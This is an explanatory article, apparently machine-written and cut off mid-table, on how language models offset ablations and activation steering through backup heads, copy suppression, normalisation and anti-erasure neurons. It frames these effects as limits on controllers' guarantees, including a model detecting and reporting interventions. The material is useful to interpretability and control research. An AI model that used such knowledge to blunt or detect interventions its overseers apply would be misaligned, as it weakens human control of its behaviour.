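# How language models compensate for and detect changes to their internals, and what this means for controlling them

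## Interventions inside a language model, and what it means to bound their effect

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Anyone running the network can read and change all the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers use this access to switch off part of the network, or to push its internal state in a chosen direction, and then compare the output with the ordinary one. They do this to find out which parts of a model produce which behaviour, and increasingly to control that behaviour, for example to make a model less likely to flatter its users.

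After an intervention changes part of a language model, the rest of the network keeps computing on altered inputs, and its results may offset the change. Later parts may do what a removed part would have done, or a model that an experimenter pushes towards an unrelated topic may return to the question. Compensation is any response that offsets an intervention, whatever the mechanism. Detection means that the model reports, when asked, that an intervention took place. Both matter to anyone who wants to guarantee in advance how large or small an intervention's effect will be.

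### The residual stream, the logits and the logit lens

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose several attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the present one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers read from it and write to it. If a is the output of the attention part of layer l and m that of the MLP, the stream after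 layer l is

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

so that the final vector is the original token vector plus everything that any layer has written. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, which a later layer can do by writing the negative.

The model divides the final vector by a scale factor that depends on the vector's length (normalisation), then multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so researchers often subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit before they compare two runs.

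All layers write into the vector that the unembedding matrix finally reads, so one can also apply that matrix early, a technique called the logit lens. Applied to the stream halfway through the network, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. It also works on the output of a single layer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), named after its term for one attention layer taking over when another is gone, uses it this way and holds the scale factor at its value from the ordinary run. This makes unembedding linear, so a token's logit is the sum of what the separate parts contribute to it, and "this layer adds 2.0 to the logit of *Rome*" has an exact meaning. However, the logit lens misses information that favours no particular token and that only later layers use.

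### Removing a component

Ablating a component means running the model as usual but replacing that component's output with another value. The choice of replacement matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This is easy to do, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and need not be neutral. Later layers may receive a residual stream unlike any in training, which makes it hard to tell whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input was unusual. Mean ablation instead inserts the component's average output over a set of prompts. This preserves what the component writes on every prompt and removes what is specific to the current one, although the average may itself be a vector that no real prompt produces.

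Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it had on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the component's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and substitutes the saved output. Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so the substitution changes only the information about which landmark it is. A component that does the same thing on both prompts will look irrelevant in this test, even if the model could not answer without it.

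McGrath and colleagues regard resample ablation as probably the most principled choice, because the model itself produced every inserted value. Each replacement also adds its own content (here, something about Paris), so they average the effects of many replacements. They warn against equating this with mean ablation, which inserts a single average output. In a nonlinear network, that can give a different result from averaging the effects of many real outputs. A statement such as "removing this head lowers the logit by 0.5" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the head's output, and on which prompts.

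### Adding a vector

Activation steering leaves every component in place and adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and the size and sign of α set the strength and direction of the push.

The vector usually comes from prompts that differ in one respect. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, take a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the model on each word, record the stream at one layer, and subtract the second record from the first. One pair is noisy, because two words differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average over a whole dataset. Each item in it is a multiple-choice question that appears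 twice, once with the answer letter that matches the behaviour of interest and once with the letter that matches its opposite. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, one letter would stand for agreeing with the user's opinion. With N questions, the steering vector is

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter)],

where h is the stream at the position of the letter. Whatever the two versions share cancels in the subtraction, and differences peculiar to one question tend to cancel in the average. During generation Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, with a positive multiplier for more of the behaviour and a negative one for less.

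An intervention can also remove a direction. If v has length 1, h′ = h − (h·v)v removes exactly the part of the stream that lies along v. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) treat addition and removal as complementary tests in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

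Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes as a shallow, wide network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction and an activation that measures how strongly the entry is present. One can multiply the direction by α and add it to the stream, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) does.

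The same operation is called concept injection when the vector represents a known concept and the purpose is to test whether the model detects it.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

The size of an intervention's effect depends on whether the rest of the network was free to respond. Suppose that component A adds 2.0 to the logit of "Rome", a later component B adds 0.3, and everything else adds 2.7. If an experimenter replaces A's output with zeros, B's output may also change, because B reads from the residual stream. The table shows the four runs needed to separate the effects.

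| Run | A adds | B adds | Rest adds | Logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| A removed, B held at its ordinary output | 0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| A kept, B given the output it had without A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 |

The direct effect of removing A is the change in the logit with everything else frozen, from 5.0 to 3.0, or −2.0. The total effect is the change once B has responded, from 5.0 to 4.4, or −0.6. The indirect effect is the part that passes through B. To measure it, the experimenter keeps A in place and sets B's output to what it was when A was removed, which raises the logit from 5.0 to 6.4, or +1.4. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect (−2.0 + 1.4 = −0.6).

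*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair, which is compensation by later components within one pass through the network after an ablation, as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed component's direct effect. Here that is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. This figure doesn't show how B came to respond. B's direct effect might have been −1.4 in the ordinary run and risen to 0 when A was removed, and all three effects would have been the same. In that case, B was already partly offsetting A before the ablation, and no component took over A's role.

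An indirect effect need not offset anything. If B had depended on A for its input, B's contribution would have fallen too, and the total loss would have exceeded 2.0. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Some components have only an indirect effect. For example, a component at an earlier token position can affect the next token's logit only through an attention head that carries its information forward. The addition above also assumes a fixed scale factor. In a real run, removing A changes the length of the final vector, which changes the normalisation and makes every other contribution grow or shrink a little. Normalisation can therefore be part of the response, although interpretability researchers often approximate it as linear or ignore it.

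Steering vectors also have direct and indirect effects, but the balance between them is different. Someone who adds a sycophancy vector in a middle layer cares little about which tokens the vector favours when read through the logit lens. The method works only if the vector changes what later layers compute, so the indirect effect is the intended one. Freezing everything downstream to prevent compensation would therefore remove the intended effect too.

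### Steerability and controllability

Wang and colleagues measure steerability as the share of test responses that show the intended change and remain coherent. Because this is an average over a test set, it can be high even when the intervention goes badly wrong on some inputs.

A company might want its customer-service model to write formally. A classifier scores the formality of each reply from 0 to 1, and the company wants 0.8. Without steering, the reply to each of a hundred test prompts scores 0.5. A steering vector raises the score by 0.3 on eighty of the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other twenty. The average rises by 0.2, so formality is steerable on average, but twenty prompts now get less formal replies. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls such inputs anti-steerable and argues that a steering vector has to shift behaviour the right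 way on all inputs to be useful.

Controllability is the stronger property. The term comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating machines and processes, and *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies its definitions to generative models. For a given starting prompt, the reachable set contains every output value that some permitted input can produce, where the input may be a further prompt or a steering vector. A model is controllable on a range of values if every starting prompt can reach every value in that range. In the example, if no permitted vector or strength brings the twenty resistant prompts to 0.8, the company cannot control formality at that level, even if the average is good.

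The definition allows a different input for each prompt. A negative α might bring the twenty to 0.8. The model would then count as controllable on those prompts, but the company would have to know beforehand which prompts need the opposite sign. A single vector applied at a single strength to whatever customers type has to meet a much harder requirement.

### What a controller wants to guarantee

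A controller, the person or program that applies an intervention, wants a lower and an upper bound on its effect. The intervention should have at least the intended effect on every input in a stated range, and no more effect than is allowed. If the aim is to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, the lower bound might require that the logits of correct answers fall by at least 2.0, and the upper bound might require that answers about ordinary chemistry hardly change. Wang and colleagues similarly want a steering direction to overlap as little as possible with other behaviours and with general ability.

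Compensation can push an intervention's effect below its lower bound. If an engineer measures a component's contribution to a logit as 2.0 with the logit lens and removes the component on that basis, the logit falls by only 0.6 because other components make up the rest.

An engineer who strengthens an intervention to offset the model's compensation risks exceeding the upper bound on its effect. Suppose that a steering vector directly adds 2.0 logits per unit of α, and that later components cancel 70% of this, leaving 0.6. To get the intended 2.0 logits, the engineer raises α to about 3.3. On a prompt where the later components don't respond, the same setting adds about 6.7 logits, which exceeds the limit if the permitted maximum is 3.0.

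A bound on an intervention's effect on one logit also does not bound its effect on a whole reply. Each generated token becomes part of the model's input, so the model's response to the intervention can build up over several sentences, as when a reply that began off topic returns to the question. If the model can also report the intervention, the reply may reveal something the controller meant to hide from the reader.

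The total effect of an intervention on any single prompt is easy to measure by running the model with and without the intervention and subtracting the results. McGrath and colleagues note that this is unusual, since researchers in most fields that study causes don't know the full causal structure and can't intervene at will. A formal bound is harder to establish because it must also cover prompts that nobody has run. The average amount of compensation is little help here, because the lower bound depends on the prompt where the model compensates most, and the upper bound depends on the prompt where it compensates least or where later components amplify the change.

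## Removing attention layers and heads: the hydra effect

Researchers first came across self-repair in 2022, while tracing how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, chooses between two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

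### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Three heads in the last few layers contribute most to predicting the correct name. From the final token, they attend mainly to that name and copy whatever name they attend to into the prediction. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. To check that they had not missed any others, they removed all three at once by mean ablation. The averages came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so they kept the grammatical information but not the information about which name to choose. To the researchers' surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

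They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the logits, and found some that had not stood out before. They called the eight strongest backup name mover heads. Their behaviour in the intact model varied. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of the current clause.

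A head can contribute more after an ablation without being the reason the output survives, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the backup heads by freezing them, which means holding them at their ordinary outputs. The intact model's logit difference on the test prompts was 2.57. Removing the name movers lowered it to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads as well lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that they account for part of the repair. This drop is smaller than the 1.11 logits the backup heads had gained, perhaps because later components respond to the freezing.

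Gong and colleagues also found that the response depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage the removal does. They ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered after the name movers were removed. This ranking placed a true backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead removed random sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the figure dropped to about 40%. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, so studying a model without removing anything can easily miss its backup heads.

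### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attend to the correct name, as the name movers do, but lower its logit. They guessed that these heads help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the stronger of the two, head 7 of layer 10, does on ordinary web text.

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

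1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, here "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes to the residual stream in a way that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps in the head's weights. For 96% of tokens in the vocabulary, predicting the token made the head attend to it more than to any other. For 85%, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They then deleted everything the head does except these two steps, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

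Copy suppression produces self-repair without any component taking over the function of the removed heads. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit for "Mary" by less. The researchers measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change across all later heads.

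When the name movers copy a name, suppressing heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the backup heads attend to the correct name more and copy it more strongly. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads normally attend less because of the direction in the residual stream that raises the name's logit. When they removed this direction from the name movers' influence on the later heads, most backup heads hardly changed their response. Some other part of the name movers' output must control them, but the experiment did not identify it.

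### Whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model than GPT-2 Small, and on a broader task than choosing between two names. They used Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they removed one layer's attention output at the last token by resample ablation and averaged the effects of 15 replacements. In every run, they used the logit lens to record how much each layer contributed to the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

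McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer had contributed to it. If later layers rely on the removed layer, the drop should be larger than its contribution, because they suffer too. Outside the late layers, the size of the drop was only weakly related to the layer's contribution.

In one of the researchers' examples, later layers compensated for the removal of attention layer 18. The contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially, which is an instance of the hydra effect, while the other attention layers stayed almost the same. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the likely token, lowered it less. The researchers conceded that the comparison with the hydra, which grew new heads, is loose because the model, unlike the monster, usually ends up worse off.

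To cover all layers and prompts, they defined the compensatory effect. If DE is a layer's direct effect and ΔDE is its direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before, then the compensatory effect of removing attention layer m is

CE = Σ ΔDE(later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE(MLPs from layer m onwards).

The MLP of layer m counts because it comes after that layer's attention. In the earlier example, where removing A raised B's contribution from 0.3 to 1.7, the compensatory effect is 1.4.

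For each layer, McGrath and colleagues then plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect of the removed layer, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The direct effect best predicted the compensatory effect at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope of the line, which measures how much of the lost contribution comes back, was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the repair was incomplete. At middle layers, about 70% of the lost logits returned, so removing a layer that had contributed 2.0 logits would leave a net loss of about 0.6.

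The relationship does not hold for the earliest and latest layers. Removing an early layer does great damage, but the layer has almost no direct effect for the response to match. A very late layer has a direct effect, but few layers come after it that could respond.

### Repair and erasure

A rise in later contributions can come about in two ways, which McGrath and colleagues separate with a toy model:

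y = x + f(x, u).

Here u is the input, x is a component that copies it (x = u), f is a later component, and y is the output. An experimenter sets x to 0. If y does not change, f must have compensated, which it can do in two simple ways.

In erasure, f(x, u) = −x. The later component always cancels the earlier one, so y is 0 before and after the ablation. In self-repair, f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise, so the later component does nothing until the earlier one fails. The table gives the values for u = 2.

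| | f before | y before | f after x is set to 0 | y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In both rows, f rises by 2 and the ablation's total effect is zero, so only the value of f in the intact model distinguishes the two cases.

In Chinchilla 7B, the source of the response depended on the depth of the removed layer. When the researchers removed earlier layers, later attention layers accounted for a considerable part of the response. By layer 22, the MLPs predicted the response better than the attention layers did, and at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs that had been erasing the layer's output. So the 92% figure, the most regular compensation in the study, mostly reflects MLPs erasing less once that output was gone, and has little to do with a second attention layer compensating for the first. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026)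 go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that ablating a component doesn't recruit any others.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a small part of the text a model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore used ordinary text and removed one head at a time, replacing its output with one from an unrelated passage. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, most of them on one million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models.

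They applied their measure of self-repair to the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to this logit. The replacement output is unrelated to the current passage, so it contributes about 0, and ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is (−0.2) − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed positive self-repair. The repair was partial, because removing these heads still lowered the logit on average across all tokens. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so averaging over all text would mix their real effects with noise. To compare the models, the researchers therefore used the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

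Self-repair varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, with a wide scatter. For the other two, there was no clear relationship between how much the head contributed to a token's logit and how much the logit fell when the head was removed. On some tokens, removing the head raised the logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal raises the logit by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6 and the model predicts that token better without the head. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar scatter when removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that this was because so much was removed at once, but the scatter in single heads counts against that explanation.

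Partial self-repair does little harm when a researcher only wants to know which heads matter for a task, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and will still stand out when their measured effects are a third of their true size. Predicting how far a logit will fall on a particular token is much harder, and no fixed correction, such as assuming that 70% of the lost logit is restored, will work. The two mechanisms that Rushing and Nanda identified help to explain why.

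### The contribution of normalisation

The first mechanism is the normalisation before the unembedding, which involves no head or MLP. This operation, LayerNorm or its simpler variant RMSNorm, divides the final residual stream vector by a scale factor S proportional to the vector's length. When an ablation shortens the vector, S shrinks and all remaining contributions grow.

The calculation is simplest for a head that has no other components after it. Let r be the final residual stream and w the direction that raises the logit of the correct token. In the intact model,

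logit = (r · w) / S.

The ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the scale factor to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (r · w + Δh · w) / S′.

The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale factor, is ΔDE = (Δh · w) / S. Substituting this gives logit′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE), and therefore

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Subtracting ΔDE leaves the self-repair:

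self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE).

If the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then normalisation returns 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19 logits, more than a third of the loss. At a ratio of 1.06 it would return 0.57 logits, more than the head had contributed. The amount returned depends on the remaining logit and hardly at all on the size of the removed contribution, which is one reason repair can overshoot.

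The scale factor usually shrinks, because a head that strongly supports the correct token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Its output lengthens the vector, while a replacement from an unrelated passage does not. Rushing and Nanda checked this with a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. The ratio S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. In this model the attention and MLP parts of a layer work in parallel, so only normalisation follows a last-layer head. Zero ablation of another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit even where the head had been helping. An experimenter using zero ablation there would partly be measuring how the zeros change the vector's length.

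It is uncertain how much of self-repair normalisation explains. Rushing and Nanda tentatively give a figure of 30%. For each token, they divided the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect. Some of these fractions were enormous because the direct effect was close to zero, so they kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, clipped the fractions to between 0% and 100%, and averaged them. They warn that the result depends on these choices. The average could also be 30% if normalisation restored more than the head's whole contribution on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others.

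Later tests on narrower tasks found a smaller role for normalisation. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small while holding the scale factors at their ordinary values, and the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much as it did without this control. Ahmad and colleagues studied models from four families that judged whether statements were true, and attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation. These results concern particular heads and neurons that respond strongly, whereas Rushing and Nanda averaged over many heads in many layers, including last layers where only normalisation can respond. Normalisation's share of the response probably depends a lot on where the ablation is made.

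### Anti-erasure neurons

The second mechanism is a finer-grained version of the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If an experimenter removes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts its 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It resembles copy suppression, except that an MLP neuron does the subtracting instead of an attention head.

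To find such neurons, they removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer compensated most. On each token, they picked the neuron whose contribution to the correct logit had risen most. In most cases, this neuron had lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so measuring only its total contribution would have missed the neurons that lowered it.

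A small number of neurons can account for much of the response. When the researchers removed one late head from Llama-7B, the single most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons respond most changes from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. This helps explain the variation in self-repair. It also means that switching off a fixed handful of neurons cannot prevent the compensation.

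Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons hardly react to an ablation, while the other 40% change slightly, some up and some down. These changes mostly cancel when summed. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive neuron was typically an eraser in the intact model, so anti-erasure cannot be the only mechanism in that layer.

### How repair changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the separate repair mechanisms together. In the task of choosing between two names, they used zero ablation to remove the heads that carry the correct name to the output. They then split the repair into three parts that add up to the total: suppressing heads subtracting less, the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. The other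 heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, the suppressing heads 0.32 and normalisation 0.14.

The same researchers compared six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The developers had trained all six on the same text in the same order, so size was the main difference. When the models lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the smallest recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it lost, and the largest recovered about 0.12.

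The largest model has much less suppression to release, because its suppressing heads normally subtract only 0.2 logits from the preference for the correct name, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest model. Its other attention heads also compensated less on balance. In a second experiment, with a loss of about 0.8 logits, they made up for 9% of the loss that remained after the release of suppression, compared with 80% in the smallest model.

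Backup heads can be active even when the net response is small. In the second experiment, Gupta and colleagues also froze the heads that normally respond. The table shows the results for three of the six models, in logits. A negative loss means the model did better than before.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with all responses allowed | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and suppressing heads frozen |
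|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, freezing the backup heads raised the loss by 0.30 logits, although the net response of the attention heads had been only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many heads respond in opposite directions and partly cancel, but they have not tested this. In the two larger models, the loss with both groups frozen is greater than the removed heads' original contribution. Without compensation, the ablation does further damage downstream, and part of the backup heads' effect is to hide that damage.

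These results don't show that large models generally repair little. In Pythia-6.9B, about a third of the lost contribution came back, but in Chinchilla 7B, which is nearly the same size, McGrath and colleagues found that about 70% came back at middle layers. The two studies differ in the model, the task, the kind of ablation and whether they removed heads or whole layers, and any of these could explain the gap. A self-repair figure from one model and task therefore doesn't reliably predict the figure for another, even at the same scale.

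Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged without being ablated. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at 4-bit precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, but deliberately chose poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Why self-repair might exist

Self-repair seems to waste parameters. Models don't lose attention layers in normal use, so the ability to withstand such a loss should bring no advantage in training. Wang and colleagues suggested that the advantage comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. This explanation was plausible because GPT-2's design includes dropout.

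McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair does not require dropout. It still occurred in Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind trained without dropout or the related technique of skipping whole layers at random. McDougall and colleagues likewise found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. These results leave open whether dropout strengthens self-repair in models trained with it.

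McGrath and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call natural dropout. Training changes all weights at once, and an update may occasionally break a component. A network with backups would be harmed less when this happens, so training might favour backups even though they are of no use afterwards. The researchers present this as conjecture. If it is correct, components should fail during training and backups should appear in response, but the study did not track either process.

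Another possibility is that self-repair is a by-product. Normalisation repairs a logit only because the vector got shorter, so training did not have to reward the repair. Copy suppression is useful on ordinary text because it stops the model from repeating words too confidently. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of the main suppressing head, GPT-2 Small went from slightly overconfident to underconfident. If such heads form because they improve predictions, the repair after an ablation needs no separate explanation.

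Components often oppose each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and it reversed more when the previous layer wrote more strongly. Models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent early on and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through. If the previous layer were ablated, a layer that behaves this way would have less to reverse, which would look like repair. The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers suspect this is because those models use dropout. GPT-2 still has backup heads, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot be the source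 of all self-repair.

The backup heads are the hardest part to explain as a by-product of opposition, because they add support for the correct name. Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft of the final prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first to respond does the job and leaves a signal that suppresses the later ones. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. Under this hypothesis, the model would not need to be trained to compensate for missing parts.

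Several observations fit this account. The backup heads attend less to a name once the name movers have copied it, as if they had received such a signal. On general text, they sometimes move names in the intact model as well. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. In GPT-2 Medium, they added three times a head's output to that head's input. The head then contributed less, and larger multiples reduced its contribution further.

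Other observations don't fit the hypothesis. Some heads contribute more, not less, when they receive their own output. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that later components do not seem to compensate when two well-known kinds of head are removed. One kind attends to the previous token, and the other, called induction heads, continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. This is odd if several heads can usually do the same job, because models need both kinds on nearly every prompt. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may keep dedicated heads for such basic operations, and that other tasks may be too complicated for several heads to attempt in turn. The hypothesis would then apply to name moving and similar jobs, but not to much of the network.

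## Components that oppose each other before anything is removed

When a later component contributes more after an ablation, the increase alone doesn't show whether it took over from the removed component or had been cancelling it all along. Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal in steps and measured how later neurons responded. Patrawala and colleagues compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text, with nothing removed. Both groups found components that oppose each other before any intervention, which suggests that much compensation is part of the model's ordinary operation.

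### True and false statements in four models

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They took true statements from a public collection of about 1,200 facts and made a false version of each by substituting another answer of the same kind, such as a different city. They kept only the pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict (such as "True" and "true") minus the average for the wrong one.

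The researchers studied single directions inside heads and MLPs, most of them MLP neurons. A neuron always writes the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the prompt. The logit lens shows which tokens this vector promotes and suppresses. The researchers listed directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and fixed the list before running any intervention.

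In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. When the researchers gave these neurons the activations they have on the partner statement, the margin fell by 53% to 57%. The researchers call these neurons the core. Every experiment measures how the other directions on the list respond when the core's signal changes.

### The dose axis

An ablation sets the core to a single value. Ahmad and colleagues instead treat every possible value as a dose of the difference between "true" and "false". Let a(x) be the core's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the core to a value v gives the dose

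λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 2 and Δ is −2.

- Leaving the neuron at 3 gives λ = +1, the unchanged model.
- Setting it to 2 gives λ = 0, where the neuron carries no information about which statement the model is reading.
- Setting it to 1 gives λ = −1, the value it would have on the false statement.
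- Setting it to −1 gives λ = −3, which is further from "true" than the false statement itself.

Between +1 and −1, the neuron's value lies between two real activations. Beyond −1, the experimenter pushes it past any value this pair of statements produces, as often happens with strong steering.

### Measuring a neuron inside an altered model

The researchers also needed to know what a later neuron contributes while the core is at a given dose. They used one intervention inside another:

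1. Set the core to dose λ on the statement and record the verdict margin.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and record the later neuron's activation there.
3. Run the original statement again with the core still at dose λ, but give the later neuron the activation recorded in step 2.

The later neuron's contribution, E, is the margin in step 1 minus the margin in step 3. E is positive if the neuron was raising the margin for the correct verdict and negative if it was lowering it. Both margins come from runs with the same change to the core, so the damage from that change cancels. E is a total effect because all other components can still respond.

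Ahmad and colleagues found that E changes almost in a straight line as the dose changes:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how much the neuron's contribution depends on the core's signal. The intercept, *own*, is what the neuron contributes when the core carries no signal, based on information that reached it by other routes. We call a neuron with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on towards the verdict, and one with a negative slope a counterweight, because it pushes against that signal.

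### One counterweight in Gemma

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma promotes words such as "wrong". Adding its contributions on true and false statements gives the fitted line E ≈ −0.44 − 1.45λ. The table compares this line with the measurements, in logits.

| Dose λ | Contribution on the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
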